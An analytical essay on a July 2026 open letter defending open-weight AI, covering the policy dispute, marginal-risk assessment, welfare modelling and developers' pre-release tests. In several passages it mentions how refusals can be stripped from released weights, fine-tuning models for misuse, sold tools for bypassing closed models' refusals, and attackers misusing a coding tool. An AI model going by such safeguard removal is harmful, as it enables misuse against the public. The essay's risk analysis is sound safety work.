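# The arguments of the July 2026 open letter for open-weight AI

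## The letter and the dispute behind it

On 24 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers about AI models that anyone can download and run. It asked the government to support such models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. By 3 August the list of signatories on Microsoft's page had grown to more than 270 companies and organisations. The Trump administration was then considering sanctions on Chinese developers of downloadable models, and perhaps a ban on American companies using those models. Reporters took the letter as a response to those plans, although it never uses the word "China".

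### Weights, open and closed

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training, on smaller and more selective material, turn this text predictor into an assistant and teach it to refuse some requests. When someone uses the finished model, a computer converts the request into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce the next fragment of the answer, repeating this until the answer is complete. This doesn't require the training data, so anyone with the weights, the right hardware and some fairly ordinary software has the model, including its trained refusals,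 which are also stored in the weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps that file private. Customers send requests to computers the developer controls and get answers, usually for a fee per token (a word or a piece of one). Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were two of the strongest closed models in July 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer often still keeps the training data and code secret.

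"Open source" is an older and stricter term. In software it means that the human-readable code is public, under a licence that lets anybody use, alter and pass on the program for any purpose. Many open-weight models don't meet that standard, including Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the dispute. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found that its licence requires a company selling access to models as a service to sign a separate agreement with the developer before any commercial use if the revenue of its whole group exceeds 20 million dollars in twelve months. Officials and reporters often say "open source" when they mean open weights, but the letter's signatories use the term only for software.

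A holder of weights can do more with a model than a customer of a closed service can. The holder can run the model on their own machines without asking permission, and no document they feed into it has to leave the building. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, gave this as one of the good reasons American companies have for turning to Chinese models. The holder can also keep using the same version indefinitely, since nobody can withdraw it or raise its price. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of data, to add a skill or fit it to a task. They can also remove its refusals, and Uren cited research from May 2026 showing that this is quick. Researchers can record what goes on inside the model while it works, but they can't read the weights like source code, because the file holds billions or trillions of unlabelled numbers and nobody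 can tell by looking at them what the model will do. Anyone who has altered a copy can also pass it on to others.

A customer of a closed service can do these things only as far as the developer allows. The developer can log requests, filter them, ban an account, or fix a safeguard for every user at once. A developer that publishes its weights gives up those powers over copies that other people run.

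Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few individuals own the hardware to run it. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, and the developer recommends running the model on clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Most people who use such a model will rent it from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed one, but they can choose the host. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights were released, most of them at the developer's own price.

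### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4, another big Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and ahead of the other models it had tested. Uren reports similar outside rankings, with K3 third on one general index and second on another. K3 was also much cheaper than Fable 5, at 15 dollars per million output tokens against 50, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*. It looked weak only in cyber capabilities, where British and American government testers found it well below other frontier models.

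K3 was not yet an open-weight model during the week when officials talked of sanctions, or on the Friday when the letter came out. Much of the argument that followed overlooked this. Moonshot at first offered K3 only through its own apps and paid service, so the public could use it only as they would a closed model. The company had promised to release the weights by 27 July, and did so on that day. People in Washington were alarmed partly by the model itself and partly by the announcement that its weights would be released.

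Plans to keep Chinese models out of American companies were older than K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four that officials had considered the year before:

- The Commerce Department thought of putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory to warn companies off.
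- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials later left, and K3 revived the idea. All this comes from unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios. Instead of a ban, one source described a "slower and more durable" approach of procurement rules, threats of listing, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

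In public, the administration was friendlier to open models than the talk of a ban suggests. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the administration favoured open-source models but not "IP theft", and that the government could sanction those responsible, MeriTalk reported. By the 24th, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of copying an American model by covert distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, describes the government as backing open weights while threatening Chinese companies. Beijing was meanwhile considering its own limits on foreign access to Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026).

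Every measure known to be under discussion targeted models because of where they came from or how their developers had allegedly built them, not because their weights were public. The signatories were therefore defending open weights in general to a government that said it liked them. The letter still had a purpose, because Chinese developers dominated the category and there were few powerful American alternatives. A rule against Chinese models would have removed most of the strong open-weight models an American company could choose. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates of open models also feared a campaign against distillation would end up restricting models whose developers had not copied anyone.

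The American industry was also divided. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote on X on 19 July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's unnamed sources said that the labs or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but that is not the same as asking for a ban, and Anthropic has denied ever asking for one.

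### Who signed, and when

The 25 original signatories included makers of chips and servers (Nvidia, Dell), software and security companies (IBM, ServiceNow, Palantir, CrowdStrike), investors (Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator), and non-profits with roots in open-source software, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face, the site where most people download open-weight models, also signed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) listed five model developers among the signatories (Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection) and noted that all five already published weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories.

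OpenAI soon signed the letter, though its public position that week had been unclear. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, who had warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate. When journalists pressed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban on 23 July, he would say only that "having more models is a good thing", as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reports that OpenAI's name then appeared on the list while Google's was still absent. Google signed before the end of the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios'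 *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter was not changed for either company, as the text on Microsoft's page in August matches the one Nvidia published on 24 July. Both companies sell mostly closed models, so from that weekend on, the split between the letter's supporters and critics no longer closely matched the split between open and closed developers.

Anthropic never signed the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Monday 27 July (Anthropic, 2026). He opposed a ban and agreed with much of the letter, but disputed its claims about safety. Moonshot released the K3 weights on the same day, and Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance to argue that open models are "defensive assets, not liabilities". PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) counted 77 signatories. Within another week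 there were more than 270, with Amazon among the new ones.

The dispute continued in Washington after the letter. In early August the administration had a framework under which developers would show it their most capable models before release, but limits on the use of Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

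### The argument, step by step

The three-page letter opens with the history of open-source software. The signatories write that its pioneers in the 1980s challenged a belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and that the resulting software now supports most of the internet. They say the United States "now faces a similar choice" with AI.

1. Open weights widen access. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task.
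2. Open weights strengthen competition, among model developers and also among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Competition brings costs down and spreads the gains.
3. Open weights give customers control. They can keep hold of their data, adapt a model to their needs, run it where they like, and avoid dependence on one provider.
4. Open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer has no control over weights once they are out, and modified versions are hard to trace or to reverse.
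5. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability, and open models spread defensive capability across many teams.
6. Closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. People can breach or misuse them, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and reliance on a handful of them creates single points of failure.
7. Open models let a broad community study their behaviour, find weaknesses and build safeguards, as open-source programmers have done with software.
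8. Therefore prohibition is the wrong response to the risks in 4. Policymakers should widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

In the next passage, on distillation, the signatories ask lawmakers to address unlawful copying through targeted rules and leave the technique itself alone. Steps 1 to 8 of the argument do not depend on this passage.

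Set out like this, the argument is a weighing. Steps 1 to 3 are benefits and step 4 is a cost. Steps 5 to 7 do not deny the cost. They are there to show that openness also does something for security, and that the alternative has dangers of its own. But steps 1 to 7 could all be true and the conclusion false, if the risk in step 4 were large enough. To get to step 8 the signatories need one more premise, which they do not write down:

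(W) For every model that a restriction would cover, the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the added risk.

The letter gives no figures for either side of (W), and no example of a harm that a release made possible or prevented. That is forgivable in three pages, but the disagreement is over (W). The words "for every model" make (W) a strong claim, because a restriction might cover only the few most capable open models.

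The economic and security arguments also depend on different kinds of models. The economic case in steps 1 to 3 is strongest for small, cheap models. The signatories recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and running efficient, specialised models everywhere else. Step 5 depends on more capable models, because a defender whose model must match the attacker's may need one close to the frontier. A reader could therefore accept all of steps 1 to 3 on the evidence of small models without taking a position on whether Moonshot should have released K3.

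Step 8 also moves rather quickly from "do not prohibit" to "do not restrict prematurely". Licences, delays and compulsory tests all fall between a ban and no rules at all. The signatories argue against a ban, but against these lesser measures they offer only the word "premature". Their request is ambiguous too. They want to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", which could mean that restrictions generally do these things, or could refer only to the restrictions that do. Hardly anyone would dispute the second reading, but the first is a substantial claim about policy and needs evidence.

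### Huang's post and the letter's own wording

The most quoted sentence of the affair comes from the X post in which Jensen Huang shared the letter, not from the letter itself. Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*, 2026), shared it on the day it appeared, in his first post on X. "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty," he wrote (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026). He added that the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open ones.

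Huang makes his claim about safety without qualification, while the letter is more cautious. It says that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test and strengthen models, and that transparency "can be" more secure than obscurity. It calls closed models "not inherently safe", which could be true even if they are usually safer. Evidence that open models had made AI less safe so far would count against Huang's claim but would not refute most of these statements. The letter does state without hedging that open models "broaden defensive capability" and "increase transparency", and it is equally direct about competition and customer control. Huang's post and the letter differ little on innovation. The letter never uses the word "accelerate", but it does say that competition "spurs innovation".

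Critics have not always kept to the letter's wording either. Amodei rejects the view that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access "necessarily" favours defenders, but the signatories do not use that word. To test the letter fairly, one has to ask whether openness tends to help, and under what conditions, which is harder both to refute and to show.

The concession in step 4 is only two sentences long, but it removes one question from the dispute, since both sides accept that a developer cannot recall a released model. Amodei, on the other side, writes that nobody can withdraw released weights and that monitoring their use is very difficult. The signatories say less about what people do with a model after its release. The phrase "modified versions" is the closest they come to mentioning that anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals.

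The letter does not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, though it warns against driving innovation "overseas". Huang, however, told Axios that same week that the Chinese models were "excellent" and that Americans should be able to use them. The omission makes tactical sense, since a general defence of American openness is easier to sign than a defence of a Beijing start-up that the White House is accusing of theft. But it also means that the signatories never answer the objections specific to Chinese models, such as the fear of hidden backdoors.

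The signatories also don't discuss biology. The only misuse they consider is cyberattacks, where it is at least plausible that the same model helps both attackers and defenders. They don't address whether a model that could help someone make a pathogen would also help those defending against it.

The letter also sets no capability threshold. The term "open-weight models" covers both a small model that runs on a laptop and a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that needs a cluster, and the signatories do not say whether their conclusion would change at some level of capability.

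The letter does not mention testing before release. It presents evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as things that openness makes possible once people have the model. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, this requires someone to suffer the harm first, but it could also mean that a laboratory demonstration is enough, which a test before the weights are released could provide.

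## Marginal risk: the standard test for releasing weights

Premise (W), which the letter needs but never states, sets the benefits of a release against "the added risk". Added to what? People who study open-weight models usually answer with the idea of marginal risk, which compares two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it does not

Marginal risk is the expected harm if the weights are released minus the expected harm if they aren't. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Both figures count all harm in the world, not only harm done with this model. Someone who can't download it may use another model, a search engine or a textbook, so expected harm without release is rarely zero. Defenders may use the model too, and whatever harm they prevent lowers the expected harm with release, so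 marginal risk can be negative.

Absolute risk is the harm people will do with a model, regardless of what else they could have used. If a model explains well how to break into a certain kind of server, its absolute risk may be high, but its marginal risk is close to zero if anyone can already download five other models that explain it equally well.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the other means available. It concerns one person and one task, so estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how many people would use the model that way, how often they would succeed, and who would stop them. For example, a model that gives a little help to a million fraudsters may add more harm than one that gives a lot of help to three specialists.

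### Six steps for estimating it

The usual procedure comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. The 25 co-authors came mostly from universities and non-profits, though some worked at Hugging Face and Meta, which both signed the 2026 letter. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time, for instance phishing emails written for a particular victim, and works through six steps:

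1. **Threat model.** Name the misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone fraudster and a state agency have different skills and budgets.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models. People wrote targeted phishing emails long before language models could.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already stands in the way, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
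4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences. A filter that catches phishing emails whoever or whatever wrote them leaves less for a model to add.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Ask how defenders could adapt, perhaps with the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** Write down what the estimate takes for granted, for example about how quickly models will improve or attackers will adopt them.

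Developers often skip the first step. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that assessments before release routinely leave the attacker implicit or vague. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Without such a description, two teams testing the same model can reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the attacker that team assumed.

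Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six of them. Four of the seven, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The studies therefore could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the danger to society, though this did not make them wrong.

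Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They found the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had free tools for this, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded at it with an open model. The developer of a closed model who monitored its customers would also struggle to tell whether someone looking for flaws was an attacker or a defender. They found the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, amateurs could run the fine-tuned models on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

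This evidence dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. The conclusion about vulnerabilities depended on two assumptions that the researchers stated openly: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By July 2026 people were arguing about both. The 2024 paper supports the claim that open models add little cyber risk only if these assumptions still hold.

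Kapoor and colleagues also said that the procedure doesn't weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. So even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would settle only one side of (W).

### The answer depends on the baseline

"If it does not release" can describe several situations, and an assessor has to choose one as the baseline.

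One possible baseline is the open models that people can already download. Against this baseline, a release that matches those models adds almost no risk, and only a model that goes beyond them needs much scrutiny.

Another baseline is a closed model of the same ability, with its safeguards in place. Compared with that model, the release adds whatever harm the safeguards were preventing. That amount may be large or small, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer. If attackers routinely get past a closed model's safeguards, an open release adds less harm.

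The third choice is to account for the open model that a rival will soon publish. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would add 10 units of harm and 6 units of protection a month, for a net harm of 4 a month. If a rival would publish an equal open model in five months anyway, the total net harm is 20 units, because after that the world is the same either way. The total falls to 4 if the rival is only one month away.

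net cost = (monthly harm − monthly protection) × months until an equal open model arrives

The number of months multiplies the benefit as well as the harm. Had the release added 6 units of harm and 10 of protection a month, publishing would have a net benefit of 20 units with a rival five months away and only 4 with a rival one month away. A supporter who says "someone else will release this next month" has a fair argument that the release does little damage, but must also accept that it does little good.

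The baselines can also be combined. Suppose attackers can already do 7 of the 10 units of harm by bypassing a closed model's safeguards, and defenders can already get 5 of the 6 units of protection as paying customers of that model. The release then adds 3 units of harm and 1 unit of protection a month, so the net harm over five months is 10 units instead of 20, even though the released model is the same.

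The calculation assumes that harm accrues month by month, but a single catastrophe in the second month would still matter after the rival's model arrived in the fifth. It also assumes that the rival's release date is fixed, although a release may give rivals a model to build on or a reason to hurry.

The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. If two developers have equal models and each is certain that the other will publish, each correctly finds that its own release adds nothing, and both publish. A government with authority over both would compare two releases with none, and would find the full 4 units a month. The US government has such authority over American developers, but it can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. American policy should therefore include a Chinese release in the baseline unless there is some prospect of an agreement with China.

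### Small increases add up

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes marginal risk as one way to judge open releases, but warns that increases in risk from successive releases can compound. Total risk may grow substantially even if each release looked acceptable when it was assessed.

Suppose ten releases each raise the total risk by 8 per cent over what it was just before. The total is then 1.08 to the tenth power, or 2.16 times its original level, yet a rule that allowed any increase below 10 per cent would have let all ten through. The tenth release adds twice as much risk as the first in absolute terms, because the total has doubled by then, but the rule treats both as 8 per cent increases. This happens because each assessor uses a baseline that already includes the earlier releases, and nobody compares the risk after the tenth release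 with the risk before the first.

Defences also grow, however. Software companies fix flaws, firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and people learn to distrust cloned voices. In the example, defences that cut the total by 7.4 per cent after every release would keep it constant. If they cut it by only 5 per cent, the total would still rise by 29 per cent over the ten releases, much less than doubling.

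So the reply depends on how fast defences improve, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI risks. They add that AI tools can strengthen defences but may also help attackers.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) build the reply into their method in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM open-weight models, so it can't be attributed to Western closed labs. It classes a release as unacceptable when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model might pass in one year and fail in another. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights could increase society's capacity to absorb danger, provided that defenders adapt faster than attackers gain capability.

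They scale the assessment to how a model compares with the closed frontier: light checks well below it, standard checks at parity, and outside audits and continuous monitoring beyond it. They also set "red lines", outcomes defined in advance as unacceptable, so that the decision does not rest on comparisons alone. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends or postpones the release. They want developers to review from time to time whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be.

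Some fixed limit of this kind seems unavoidable, because a test that measures only the risk added by the latest release can't detect when many small increases have added up to a large one, however carefully people apply it. But if one developer respects the limit while another publishes an equivalent model, the first gives up the benefits of release and the total risk hardly changes. The limit therefore needs to bind most of the developers who could cross it, which is again a matter for governments more than for any single company.

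### A model of who is delayed

In the invented example, all attackers wait for the same rival release. In practice, a foreign intelligence service may steal the weights or train its own model while a hospital's security team waits. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds this difference into a mathematical model of welfare, meaning all benefits minus all harms, with later ones counting for less.

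In this model, a developer already has a powerful system and chooses among four policies: controlled access through a service, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can look for substitutes if the developer withholds the system. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, and their number grows when access is easy. Defenders are spread over many organisations and can also look for substitutes.

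Commey assumes that each searching group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The groups search independently, and a group either has the capability or doesn't. Sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from open weights, so they gain equally from both kinds of open release. Welfare under a policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

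where the integral runs from the day of the decision onwards and ρ is the rate at which later effects lose weight. The benefits b include privacy, competition and local control. The harm H has one part that grows with the attackers' lead over defenders and another for opportunistic misuse. I is a one-off cost for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

If the developer withholds the model, a group can expect λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years with a substitute, where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. This increases with λ, so withholding favours adversaries exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's illustrative example, ρ is 0.35 and the average wait is about 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. Adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get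 1.90.

**Who gains more from release.** Releasing a model immediately adds q·e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at date t, where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. With the same values as before, that chance after one year is 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders, so defenders gain more if q is equal. Opportunistic attackers, who find substitutes very slowly (λ near zero), gain almost all of q. Sophisticated adversaries can gain more than defenders if the model is sufficiently more useful to them. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, and they gain slightly more from its release (0.68 against 0.61).

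**When release overtakes control.** In a simplified linear version, faster substitution by adversaries always improves the case for release, because withholding then buys less. Let θ be the amount by which release would fall short if adversaries never found a substitute, as a fraction of the most that substitution could make up. Release becomes the better policy once the adversaries' rate exceeds

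λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

With θ at one half and ρ at 0.35, the threshold is 0.35, an average wait of just under three years. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss is severe enough to make θ 1 or more, there is no threshold, and release is worse than control however quickly adversaries find substitutes. There is also no threshold if release is better even with adversaries shut out completely, and in that case control is never better.

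**Whether a head start is real.** Early access helps selected defenders only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. For a one-year window, Commey's baseline values give about 70 per cent. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4) it is 11 per cent, and even an endless window would not improve it noticeably.

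Commey then compared all four policies by computer, first at the baseline values and then at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline values | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
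| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares in the last column depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they should not be read as the probability that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they were wide. Its share also rose with opportunistic misuse, from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2 per cent in the highest.

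The baseline result also depends less on security than on other benefits. Discounted harm, calculated from the published values, is almost the same under controlled access (1.69) and immediate release with safeguards (1.70). Release comes out ahead because Commey assigns it much larger other benefits, 0.34 a year against 0.08, which more than outweigh its irreversibility cost. Commey acknowledges that the order of these benefits is the most consequential assumption in the model. Someone who doubts the economic case for open weights would get a different ranking from the same equations.

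The baseline also makes the doubtful assumption that safeguards on open weights deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, because casual attackers won't bother to remove them. Tse and colleagues point out that casual attackers don't have to, since a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. If safeguards deterred less than about 42 per cent of this misuse, with every other input at its baseline value, immediate release with safeguards would do worse than controlled access.

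Nobody has measured the rates the model depends on. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber, but that is the gap between release dates, not the time a given attacker or hospital needs to get a working substitute. The model shows that "attackers will get it anyway" supports release only when combined with claims about defenders, casual misuse and irreversible loss, so anyone who uses the argument needs to estimate all three.

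### How developers have applied the test

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous someone with the weights could make it. They fine-tuned it first because an ordinary test of the finished model would have measured its refusals along with its abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, the fine-tuned versions did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for high capability.

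Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology. The leading Chinese open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

The study's result depended on the baseline. The model passed when measured against a fixed threshold, and it added at most a little beyond other open models. It nearly matched a closed model in the study's tests, but OpenAI could not monitor its use or ban users as it could with the closed model. These results are now dated, since both the models and the thresholds are from 2025, but Tse and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning one's own model for the worst case as a necessary step before an open release.

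Reflection, one of the letter's signatories, released its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in November 2026. In the accompanying *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company says that it applies a marginal-risk framework throughout, and it rates Beam "Limited", its favourable rating, for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

For cyber, a model is Limited if it doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand threats, "relative to comparable open-weight models". It is Critical if it contributes decisively to a severe attack, or to a broad erosion of defences, in a way that no released open model and no frontier model without robust safeguards would have made possible. So if two models are equally dangerous, the second can't be Critical once somebody has released the first.

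For the cyber rating, Reflection gave Beam 50 hacking exercises from the security firm Irregular, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden text within 1,000 commands. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy exercises and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved more of the 14 hard ones than all but one of the other models, but failed the single expert exercise. The two best models solved 31 of the 50. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam succeeded at 43 to 60 per cent of individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed no long attack from start to finish. Irregular concluded that Beam did not materially alter the threat.

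That is reasonable evidence that Beam, in the form tested, adds little to what attackers can already download. But the finding of no material increase depends on Chinese developers having published first. By Reflection's own account, Beam beat every Western open model in these exercises and fell short only of the leading open models, which in this comparison are Chinese, so it did add something compared with Western open models alone. It is fair to include the Chinese models, since their weights are on computers all over the world, but including them means that the most permissive developer sets the standard for everyone else.

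The gap between absolute and marginal risk is wider still in biology. Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of 13 models, on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. That is roughly twice the score that the test's makers consider better than a typical expert's. Reflection still rated the risk Limited, because four other open models scored within a percentage point of Beam. Its small trial with novices also used Kimi K3 as the comparison, rather than the internet or no help. The twelve models in Reflection's comparison group included gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had taken such care over in 2025. Fifteen months later, it was part of the baseline against which Beam's added risk looked small.

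Reflection's tests are also less severe than OpenAI's in one respect. The safety chapter has no section on malicious fine-tuning, and at least some of the biological tests counted Beam's refusals as failures. On a set of advanced biology questions, Beam declined to answer 4.9 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 37.9 per cent with refusals counted as failures and 39.8 per cent with them excluded. The difference is small there, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Reflection also says that software better suited to hacking could materially raise Beam's cyber scores.

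### The letter's missing baseline

The letter's signatories name risks but never say what a release should be compared with, and different passages suggest different comparisons. When they write that attackers already use advanced AI, existing models seem to be the baseline. When they call closed models "not inherently safe", they invite a comparison with closed models and their safeguards. Their request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" involves no comparison, since a harm can be real and demonstrated even if it would have happened without the release.

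The omission doesn't matter for most open-weight models. A small model that is less capable than those already available for download has a marginal risk near zero on almost any baseline, so (W) is easy to accept for it. The choice of baseline becomes important near the frontier. Once the Kimi K3 weights were out, an American developer could say that an open model of the same general ability would add little risk. But K3 was weak at hacking, so an American open model that matched K3 in general ability and the best closed models in hacking would have been far better at hacking than anything available for download. The letter gives a policymaker no way to distinguish that release from a harmless one.

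## The claim that defenders need open-weight models

The signatories present cybersecurity as a reason to release weights, and not only as a risk of doing so. To reach a conclusion about release, their argument about attackers and defenders (step 5) needs five premises:

1. Attackers use advanced AI.
2. Defenders therefore need comparable models.
3. Closed services do not reliably supply them.
4. Open weights do.
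5. A release helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

If all five premises hold, releasing weights makes computer systems safer on balance. The letter doesn't compare the gains to attackers and defenders, so the reader has to supply the last premise, which the conclusion depends on. Suppose a newly released model let attackers carry out fifty more break-ins a month and helped defenders stop five. The other four premises could all be true, but the release would still add 45 break-ins a month.

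The first four premises imply only that a release gives some protection. The fifth is that the protection exceeds the harm, which would make the marginal risk in cybersecurity negative. If the fifth is false, (W) could still be true, because cheaper and more private AI might be worth some extra cybercrime. But openness would then weaken security overall, and the signatories list security among its benefits. The fifth is also the premise that Amodei doubts.

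### What attackers use and what defenders need

Few people in the dispute deny that attackers use AI. Rapid7, a security company, describes a criminal market in stolen AI accounts, hijacked access keys, tools for bypassing closed models' refusals, and ready-to-use copies of open-weight models. The market is volatile and full of hype. Some of the services work, while others resell a public model at an inflated price. State-sponsored attackers use AI too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, mentions one such group that turned Anthropic's coding tool into a platform for autonomous attacks.

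Some of the AI that attackers use is therefore open-weight, and earlier releases helped create the need that the signatories want further releases to meet. This is no reason to keep those models from defenders, since nobody can take them back from attackers. But if the signatories cite attackers' use of AI as a reason for the next release, they should also consider what that release will give attackers.

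The second premise is weaker, because how good a defender's model has to be depends on the task. A company searching its own software for unknown flaws wants a model at least as good as the attacker's, since a less capable one may miss flaws that the attacker's model will find. To read a long log or find a forgotten password, it needs only a competent model that doesn't refuse the task. The best-documented case of a defender using an open-weight model involved the second kind of task.

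### The intrusion at Hugging Face

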